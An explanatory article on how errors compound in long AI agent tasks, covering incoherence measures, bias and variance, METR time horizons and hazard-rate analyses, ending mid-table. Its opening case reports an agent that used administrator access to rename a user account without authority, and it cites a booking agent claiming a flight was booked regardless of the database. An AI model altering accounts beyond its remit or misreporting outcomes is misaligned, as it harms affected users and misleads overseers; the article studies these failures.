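# Error compounding in sequential AI decisions and the measurement of incoherence in agents' actions

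## What are error compounding and incoherence in an AI agent?

Error compounding is the build-up of errors over a series of decisions that each depend on earlier ones. When a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a long task by itself, a wrong assumption at the fourth step can spoil the fortieth. Researchers use "incoherence" more loosely, for several kinds of inconsistency in a model's actions. The model may fail at a task it completed the day before, or make choices that no single goal would explain.

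Error compounding and incoherence matter because people now give AI agents work that takes hours, and a good score on short questions is weak evidence of how a long job will turn out. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers, uses its title phrase to mean that an agent may fail to finish a long job even when the model it relies on can solve a very hard problem in a single attempt.

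An agent is a language model, together with the software that runs it, that pursues a task by repeatedly acting and seeing the results. This software is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It assembles the text that the model receives (the context), carries out the actions that the model requests, such as a web search or a terminal command, and ends the run. A step is one decision of the agent, usually made up of a thought, an action and the result. A trajectory, or run, is the whole sequence of steps in one attempt at a task.

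The meaning of "agent" varies slightly. Chen and colleagues use the word only for the part that makes decisions and count the harness separately, because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and harness together, because any test of an agent tests both.

The context links an agent's steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used two harnesses of the simplest kind, which only add to the context. In such a harness, the model's input at step ten contains the task description, its nine earlier responses and their nine results, in order. Anything the model wrote at step two, right or wrong, is therefore still in its input at step ten.

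### One failed run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) opens with a failed run that shows how this can happen. The study also annotates 95 other failed runs. The opening example comes from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of 175 office tasks in a simulated software company where language models play the colleagues. The agents tested are old by now (the best in the published results completed 30% of the tasks), so the run illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show what current agents can do.

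The task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository through the company chat, then to copy the repository and start a server. The agent had logged into the chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, no server, and the account still under its false name. (*TheAgentCompany* describes what looks like the same episode as the renaming of "another user"; Wang and colleagues, who reconstruct the run from the released log, identify the account as the agent's own.)

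Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything in the outside world, and everything else followed from them.

Reliability engineers have terms for analyzing such a run. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. A fault is the presumed cause of an error. An error is an incorrect state in some part of the system that may lead to a failure later. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service. Many errors never cause a failure, because something corrects them or because nothing later depends on them.

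In the chat example, the fault is that the agent chose to rename an account when it could have searched the staff directory. The wrong states are the false name in the company's records and the assumption, in the agent's context, that Alex Turner has received a question. The failure is the missing repository and server. Writers on AI agents mostly use "error" for any wrong step, so "wrong state" is a less ambiguous term for the result of that step.

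These distinctions are useful when a run ends well. Suppose the agent had noticed its mistake, found the real Alex Turner and finished the job. That would be a recovery, meaning success at the task despite an earlier mistake, and a test that checked only the repository would find no problem. The agent would still have altered a user account without authority, which Wang and colleagues count as a violation regardless of the final result. The agent's own report can also be misleading. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, whatever the agent says.

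### Two meanings of compounding

People use "compounding" for two different processes. One is accumulation, which Wang and colleagues call "repeated exposure". In this process, the agent is no worse at later steps than at earlier ones, but a longer task gives it more chances to fail. For example, if an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it will get both steps of a two-step task right 81% of the time.

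One mistake can also make another more likely. For example, the second step might still go right nine times in ten after a correct first step, but only five times in ten after a wrong one. The share of flawless runs stays at 81 in 100, because those runs have no earlier mistake to affect the second step. However, the share of runs in which both steps are wrong rises from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100. This effect, which could be called compounding by dependence, therefore appears after the first mistake in a run. It doesn't change the success rate on a task where any mistake means failure, but it can make a large difference on a task where mistakes can be repaired.

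The chat run is an example of dependent errors. The agent kept waiting because of an assumption already in its context, and it didn't act on either of the two results that showed evidence of the problem. An observer who counted each turn of waiting as a new mistake would wrongly conclude that the agent erred at nearly every step.

The two processes are hard to tell apart using records of past runs. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent. With the model GPT-4, its edits to files eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have left the agent in a worse position, or the files on which edits fail may just be more difficult, so the next edit would have gone badly anyway. We can't tell which from a raw comparison like this, because mistakes don't occur at random across tasks.

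### Why the same agent acts differently on the same task

We have not yet explained the chances of success and failure. Why would an agent act differently when it faces an identical task a second time?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely one.

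Runs at temperature 0 still differ in practice, though one would expect them to be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains this for the services through which most people use these models. Bjarnason and colleagues list the usual causes: the limited precision of computer arithmetic, the division of work among processors, and the grouping of requests into batches. Each can shift a probability very slightly, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks higher. An agent's environment adds further variation, since a tool may respond a moment later or return something different.

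Changing one word in a chatbot's answer often leaves the meaning intact, but a changed word in an agent's output goes back into its context and can affect every later step. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on a set of software-repair tasks and compared repeated attempts token by token. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different strategies for solving the problem. So sampling introduces small differences, and they grow because each step depends on the previous one.

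### Four meanings of incoherence

The word "incoherent" covers at least four properties of an agent.

Between-run scatter is the variation in an agent's outcomes or actions when it repeats the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another run.

Error clustering describes how an agent's mistakes are distributed across runs. Two agents may each make ten mistakes in ten runs, but one makes a single mistake in every run while the other makes all ten in one run.

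Choices are contradictory when they cannot all come from one set of preferences. Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay £30 for a kettle and £20 for a toaster. Asked another question, it estimates that the same customer would pay £15 to exchange the toaster for the kettle, but the first two estimates imply £10. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran checks of this kind and concluded that no single scale of value could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

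Lack of a single goal is the broadest of the four. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether very capable systems will fail by systematically pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that further no goal. An example of a hot mess is an agent that runs a simulated vending business, forgets its own orders and then gets stuck in a loop. Chen and colleagues define coherence as actions that stay consistent, from step to step, with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan for reaching it.

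A model's choices can contradict each other without any scatter. For example, a model that always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A has zero scatter because it gives the same answers every time, but those answers don't fit any ranking. Real models show a noisier version of this. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether the inconsistencies in models' choices could be random noise around one underlying ranking, and rejected that explanation for every combination of model and dataset it tried.

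Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a perfectly coherent model can still vary its answers, either because a question has several reasonable readings or because the model is indifferent between the options. They cite experiments that forced models to choose which nation's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so some of the earlier variation may have been nearly random choice between options that the model did not rank. Graham and colleagues prefer to call two answers incompatible only if no single agent could sincerely endorse both.

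*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives a numerical example of the separation, though for probability judgments and not for actions. Potash asked seven models for the probability of an event, asked separately for other probabilities from which it can be calculated, and measured the gap between the direct and calculated answers. Two models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average gap, roughly six percentage points for events near even odds. Their answers also moved by similar amounts when Potash reworded the questions. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, while more of Gemini's persisted under every wording. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini on a log-odds scale. Asking again and averaging the answers would reduce GLM's kind of inconsistency but not Gemini's. The margins of error for the two figures overlap, so the contrast is more useful as an illustration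 than as a ranking of the models.

The chat run fits the scheme awkwardly. Its errors cluster about as tightly as errors can, yet the agent's waiting served one recognisable purpose, to get a reply from Alex Turner. We also can't measure scatter from a single run.

### Bias and variance

Much of the work on incoherence in AI borrows an older statistical division of error into bias and variance. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, explains the division with teams of five friends at a shooting range. Each team shares a rifle, and each member fires one shot. One team's shots land close together but well off the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. This is bias, a consistent deviation from the target. Another team's shots scatter widely but are roughly centred on the bull's-eye. This is noise, or variance, the scatter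 of shots around the team's own average. A team can have both kinds of error, and a good team has very little of either.

An agent's runs are like shots at a target, with the correct result as the bull's-eye. Suppose the right answer to a question about a delivery is 10 days. An agent that answers 13 in each of three runs has a bias of 3 and no variance, and its average squared error is 9. A second agent that answers 7, 10 and 13 is right on average, so its bias is zero, and its variance and average squared error are both 6. A third agent that answers 10, 13 and 16 has both bias and variance, and its average squared error is 15, the sum of the bias squared (9) and the variance (6). Averaging the answers from many runs would give the right result for the second agent but would still give 13 for the first.

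Kahneman and colleagues also point out that someone looking at the back of a target, where the bull's-eye is invisible, can see how scattered a team's shots are but not whether the team is accurate or biased. Similarly, researchers can measure how much an agent's runs differ without knowing the correct result, but bias exists only relative to a target that somebody has chosen.

Hägele and colleagues apply this division to AI failures and measure incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. They interpret failures dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. Bias may have other causes, though. At the shooting range, a bent gunsight puts every shot in the same wrong place even when the team is aiming at the target.

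## How fast does success fall as a task gets longer?

In the earlier example, an agent with 90% accuracy per step completes 81% of two-step tasks. Each further step multiplies the chance of success by the accuracy per step, p, so the agent completes a task of N steps with probability p^N. This holds only if p is the same at every step, the result of one step doesn't change the chances at another, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents break all three conditions, but the formula is still a useful baseline because a measured curve well above or below it needs an explanation.

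An agent with 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 is 0.37. If accuracy per step is p, success falls to a level s at the number of steps N where p^N = s, so N = ln(s)/ln(p). For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this gives 69 steps, the agent's 50% horizon.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
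|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 60% lengthens the horizon by about a third of a step, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 69 steps.

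*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the horizon formula and uses it to argue that tests on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. For the 50% horizon to double with every new model, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, accuracy per step must rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Someone who tested only single steps would see the gains shrink from 21 percentage points to one and might conclude that progress had almost stopped.

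High accuracies are also hard to measure on short tasks. An agent that errs once in 10,000 steps and one that errs once in 100,000 will both probably make no mistakes in a test of 1,000 steps.

### LeCun's divergence argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same formula to language models. He assumed that each token a model writes has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that the text can never return. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that this problem is inherent in generating text one token at a time, and that only a major redesign would remove it.

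If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never is. The algebra is sound, but its assumptions are disputed. It assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token and, more importantly, that they can't be repaired. A model that writes a wrong line in a calculation can detect the contradiction a few lines later and redo the line, so the text contains an error but the answer is right. Sinha and colleagues derive their result from assumptions similar to LeCun's and call it illustrative. They note that real models don't keep a constant accuracy and may correct their mistakes.

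Success falls more slowly when an agent can repair its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of its steps but immediately repairs nine in ten of those mistakes. Only one step in a thousand then does lasting damage, so the 50% horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. The decline is still exponential, but ten times slower. If the agent can eventually repair any mistake, success levels off above zero. For example, an agent that goes off track at 1% of its steps and, once off track, has a 20% chance of recovering at each step will be on track about 95% of the time, however long the task is.

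LeCun's argument therefore holds for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as a message sent to the wrong customer. Even for these, it does not establish how large e is. Sinha and colleagues report that GPT-5, a 2025 model, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of looking up numbers and adding them in a single response. Under LeCun's formula, that requires an error rate well below one in a thousand per step, and an even lower one per token, since each step takes several tokens. So even if success declines exponentially in theory, the decline may not matter at the task lengths people need.

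### METR's time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent may do in five steps what another does in fifty. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

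Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at the number. The version of the test that they analyse has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that scores the result. METR pays experienced engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timing and uses an expert's figure. The AI model then attempts every task several times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success P to the human time t:

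ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects how capable the model is, and β reflects how steeply its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose β is about 0.69, so each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would then complete 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The baseline p^N, drawn through the same two-hour point, gives 25% and 6%. METR's curve therefore predicts more success on very long tasks than a constant risk of error would.

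The horizon is a measure of difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

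### The latest figures

Horizons have grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the second number literally. Its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

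On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing figures from The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is shorter than the 196.5 days METR (2026) calculated in January for its whole record and somewhat shorter than the about 131 days it found for models released since 2023.

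Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase in a year. If the baseline held and the number of steps rose in proportion to human time, the error rate per step would have to fall by 90% each year, for example from 1% to 0.1%.

The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is expected because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't change their growth rate.

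Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. This happens because the logistic fit is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, and a few such failures make the whole curve shallower.

Equal proportional increases in task length may also not bring equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found almost no increase between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

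The most contested point is how far these figures apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. These ratios depend on a conversion from a different index of AI capability, so they are a stronger objection to forecasts built on METR's measurements than to the measurements themselves. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models in the November update had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of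 the evaluations useful. The trend is therefore good evidence about long tasks with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about long tasks in general.

### A test of the baseline

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) set out to test whether success falls faster than p^N. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped them by estimated human completion time: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30), long (30 to 120) and very long (over 120). Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long.

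Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than the baseline, which treats a long task as four short ones in a row. Their clearest example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks. Its baseline for long tasks is therefore 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but it completed only 22.2% of them.

The average shows the opposite. The ten models achieved 50.5% on long tasks, far above 0.763^4, which is about 34%. The same calculation for each model shows that Qwen3 30B is an exception.

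| Model | Short tasks | Baseline for long tasks | Result on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
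| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Average | 75.9% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

(The ten short-task scores average 75.9%, slightly less than the published 76.3%.)

Eight of the ten models did better than the baseline on long tasks. The claim has more support on medium tasks, each of which Khanal and colleagues treat as two short ones. Six models fell below the baseline on medium tasks, though GLM-4.5 Air missed it by only 0.2 percentage points. Mistral Nemo had the most striking shortfall, with a success rate of 12.1% against a predicted 28.6%.

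Even the Qwen3 30B result is uncertain. Its short-task score has a margin of error of ±8.6 points, and raising that score to the fourth power to get the baseline magnifies the uncertainty. The baseline could be from about 20% to 51%, which includes the observed 22.2%.

The exponent is also a guess. Measured by the time people need, every long task is at least six times as long as any short one. With an exponent of six, the baseline for Qwen3 30B falls to 19%, and all ten models then beat the baseline. But human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Their score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

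### What averaging does to the comparison

The table contains two different baselines for the average model. Raising the average short-task score to the fourth power gives about 34%, but raising each model's score to the fourth power and then averaging gives 45.6%. The second figure is higher because strong models lose little as tasks get longer, while weak models cannot fall below zero. Take two models with short-task scores of 95% and 55%. Their average is 75%, and 0.75^4 is 32%. But the models' own baselines are 81% and 9%, which average 45%. (This is a case of Jensen's inequality: for a curve that bends upwards, as x^4 does, the average of the results is at least as high as the result for the average.)

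Averaging over models thus explains about 12 of the 17 points by which the ten models seemed to beat the baseline. The same effect operates within each model, because each score in the table is an average over 99 tasks. If a model always solves three quarters of the tasks at every length and never solves the rest, its success stays at 75% however long the tasks become. METR's results for GPT-5 are partway to this extreme, since the model always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third. A model can therefore beat the baseline without correcting any mistakes. A proper test of p^N would lengthen the same task by known numbers of steps, but Khanal and colleagues compare different tasks at each length. This difference in tasks probably explains why average success rises slightly from long to very long tasks, which no version of the baseline allows.

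When success falls faster than the baseline, Khanal and colleagues attribute the drop to correlated errors, because an agent that has formed a wrong hypothesis tends to persist in it. Agents may well behave like this, but for a given accuracy per step, correlated errors would raise the success rate, because errors that cluster in the same runs leave more runs without any errors. The agent with 90% accuracy per step completes 81% of two-step tasks if its errors are independent, but 90% if they always occur together.

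A simpler explanation is that longer tasks are harder from the beginning. GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it completed the first subtask 1% of the time on short tasks and 25% of the time on very long ones. A failure on the first subtask can't result from mistakes on earlier ones, though Khanal and colleagues read this increase as a sign of correlated errors.

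## Does the risk of failure rise or fall during a task?

The baseline p^N assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail at every step of a task. The risk could instead fall, perhaps because most failures come from misunderstanding the job at the start. Or it could rise, perhaps because the agent has more and more material to keep track of. The direction matters when dividing up an agent's work. If the risk falls, an agent that has worked correctly for an hour is less likely to fail in the next hour than a fresh agent is in its first. If the risk rises, splitting a long job into pieces may be better.

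Researchers call the risk of failure during a task the hazard, meaning the chance that an agent fails at the next step or minute if it hasn't failed so far. In work on METR's data, minutes refer to the time a person would need for the task.

### A half-life for each agent

The simplest possibility is that the hazard stays constant throughout a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed this as an explanation of METR's results. Like a radioactive atom, each agent would then have a half-life, which would equal its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

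If the hazard is constant, the horizon at any other success rate should also be a fixed multiple of the 50% horizon. For the 80% horizon, the multiple is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32. METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Ord considered the resulting ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise. He judged that the half-life curve fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two.

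Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance on 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%.

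### The Weibull curve and Ord's revision

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The Weibull curve adds a number k, called the shape, which describes how the hazard changes over time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's half-life model. The hazard falls over time when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. The table compares four curves with the same 50% horizon.

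| Shape k | Hazard when elapsed time doubles | Success at a tenth of the horizon | Success at twice the horizon | Success at ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | falls by 35% | 74% | 41% | 20% |
| 0.6 | falls by 24% | 84% | 35% | 6% |
| 1 | stays the same | 93% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 2 | doubles | 99% | 6% | practically 0 |

Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard. The finding that k was significantly below 1 for every model convinced Ord. The better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. The value of k had also changed little over the years. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower by about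 the same factor at every point in a task.

The shape of the hazard curve matters most for work that requires high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 1 minute 44 seconds if its hazard were constant, but only on tasks of up to about 6 seconds if k were 0.6. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's, and the data aren't sufficient to tell which is right. METR found that the two curves predict results on unseen tasks about equally well. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and its benchmark has fewer than that in total.

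### Why a horizon curve can't show a falling hazard

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% risk of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% risk. Nobody can tell beforehand which are which. An agent attempts 100 tasks of each kind.

| Steps completed | Easy tasks still on track | Hard tasks still on track | Risk at the next step, all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 5.5% |
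| 10 | 90 | 35 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 82 | 12 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 61 | 0.5 | 1.1% |

The pooled hazard falls from 5.5% to about 2.2% after 20 steps, even though no task's own hazard changes. It falls because the hard tasks fail early, so most of the tasks still on track are easy.

The same thing happens when each task has a single fixed length, as in METR's test. In this example, the agent succeeds on 47% of 20-step tasks. A constant hazard for the whole collection would give 22% on 40-step tasks (0.47 squared), but the agent succeeds on 34%. Someone who fitted a Weibull curve to these results would find a shape parameter below 1 and might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

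"Hidden difficulty" here means differences in risk between tasks of equal length, which statisticians call frailty. Ord had already warned in a footnote to his 2025 essay that averaging over easier and harder tasks could make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

The pooled curve is still useful for some predictions. If an agent has completed 20 steps correctly and nobody knows how hard its task is, 2.2% is the best estimate of the risk at the next step. But the curve is a poor guide to the effects of intervening. A manager who believed that agents grow safer as they work would avoid handing a half-finished job to a fresh agent. In this example the handover would make no difference, because the risk depends only on the task.

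METR's data contain strong signs of hidden difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs of one model on one task, and found that in 83% of the sets the runs all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how much hidden difficulty can conceal. In Zhao's model, the chance of success on a particular task is

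exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Here Z is the task's hidden difficulty, s sets the time scale, and k sets the shape of the hazard within a task. Z can have any distribution across tasks, as long as the distribution is the same for short and long tasks. A horizon curve shows only the average over all values of Z.

The slope of METR's logistic curve, b, is scaled to equal 1 when each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. Zhao proves that a curve with slope b can come from tasks with any within-task shape k of at least b, but no lower. A slope of 0.8 therefore fits tasks whose hazard falls (k of 0.8), stays constant (k of 1) or rises steeply (k of 2). The same rule holds for Weibull curves, so Hamilton's estimate of about 0.6 shows only that the within-task shape is 0.6 or more. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard and varied the difficulty of their tasks, the fitted shape was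 0.53.

The limit applies in only one direction because averaging over tasks of different difficulty flattens a curve and never makes it steeper. A slope above 1 would therefore be evidence of a rising hazard, at least within this model. The slope is above 1 when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its slope is almost exactly 1.

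### What pairs of runs add

Repeating a task gives information about its hidden difficulty, since an agent tends to fail a hard task every time. In the example above, the agent completes a 20-step task twice in a row 34% of the time on average. Its success rate on a single 40-step task is also 34%, because under a constant hazard two runs of 20 steps carry the same risk as one run of 40.

Zhao generalises this. In the model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This factor is 2 if the hazard is constant, 1.4 if it rises with a k of 2, and 4 if it falls with a k of 0.5. Researchers can therefore measure both success rates at each task length and calculate k from the horizontal distance between the two curves. This distance shows whether the hazard rises or falls even if the hazard doesn't follow the Weibull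 formula.

The method relies on runs of the same task being independent of each other. If a server fault, for example, makes several runs fail together, the shared failure looks like hidden task difficulty. The calculation then attributes too much of the curve's flatness to differences between tasks and overestimates k, which can make a constant hazard appear to rise.

### The prefix assumption

A deeper problem is that METR observes each task at only one length, which repeated runs cannot change. Any statement about what happens during a four-hour task therefore rests on comparing it with shorter tasks. This comparison assumes that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be if they were the whole task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption.

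A record of which runs succeeded can't show whether the risk of failure rises during a task, because different patterns of risk can produce the same record. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 50% of 48-step tasks. It might also get through the first 24 steps of the longer tasks 90% of the time, with all the extra failures coming later, which would be a rising hazard. Or the longer tasks could be harder from the first step, with the risk staying constant within each of them.

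Zhao proves that this holds generally. If an agent's chance of success never improves as tasks get longer, a single survival curve can always be drawn through its success rates, as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one. In that case, no statistical method that uses only final outcomes can detect that the prefix assumption is false. Final outcomes can sometimes refute the assumption, for example if an agent does better on longer tasks. Detecting other violations requires a record of whether each run was still correct at some fixed point along the way.

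In tests by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air failed early in very long tasks, which was already a reason to doubt the assumption for agents. But the long and short tasks had different first subtasks, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of length.

### Four experiments on the same steps at two lengths

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with chained arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second, and it must report every result. If the starting number is 2 and the lists begin with 3 and 1, the first result is 7, and the next step starts from 7. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps must come from the length of the task.

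Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight runs of each problem at each length. Three used Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights. The fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which made too few mistakes on the shorter problems, so Zhao doubled the lengths. Zhao fixed the main analyses in advance but did not file the plans with an outside registry.

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task had 24 steps, compared with 573 of 800 when it had 48. Accuracy on these steps was higher in the short version for 65 of the 100 problems, lower for 17 and equal for 18. The other experiments showed the same effect.

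| Experiment | Steps compared | Task lengths | Loss of accuracy in the longer task (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | first 24 | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
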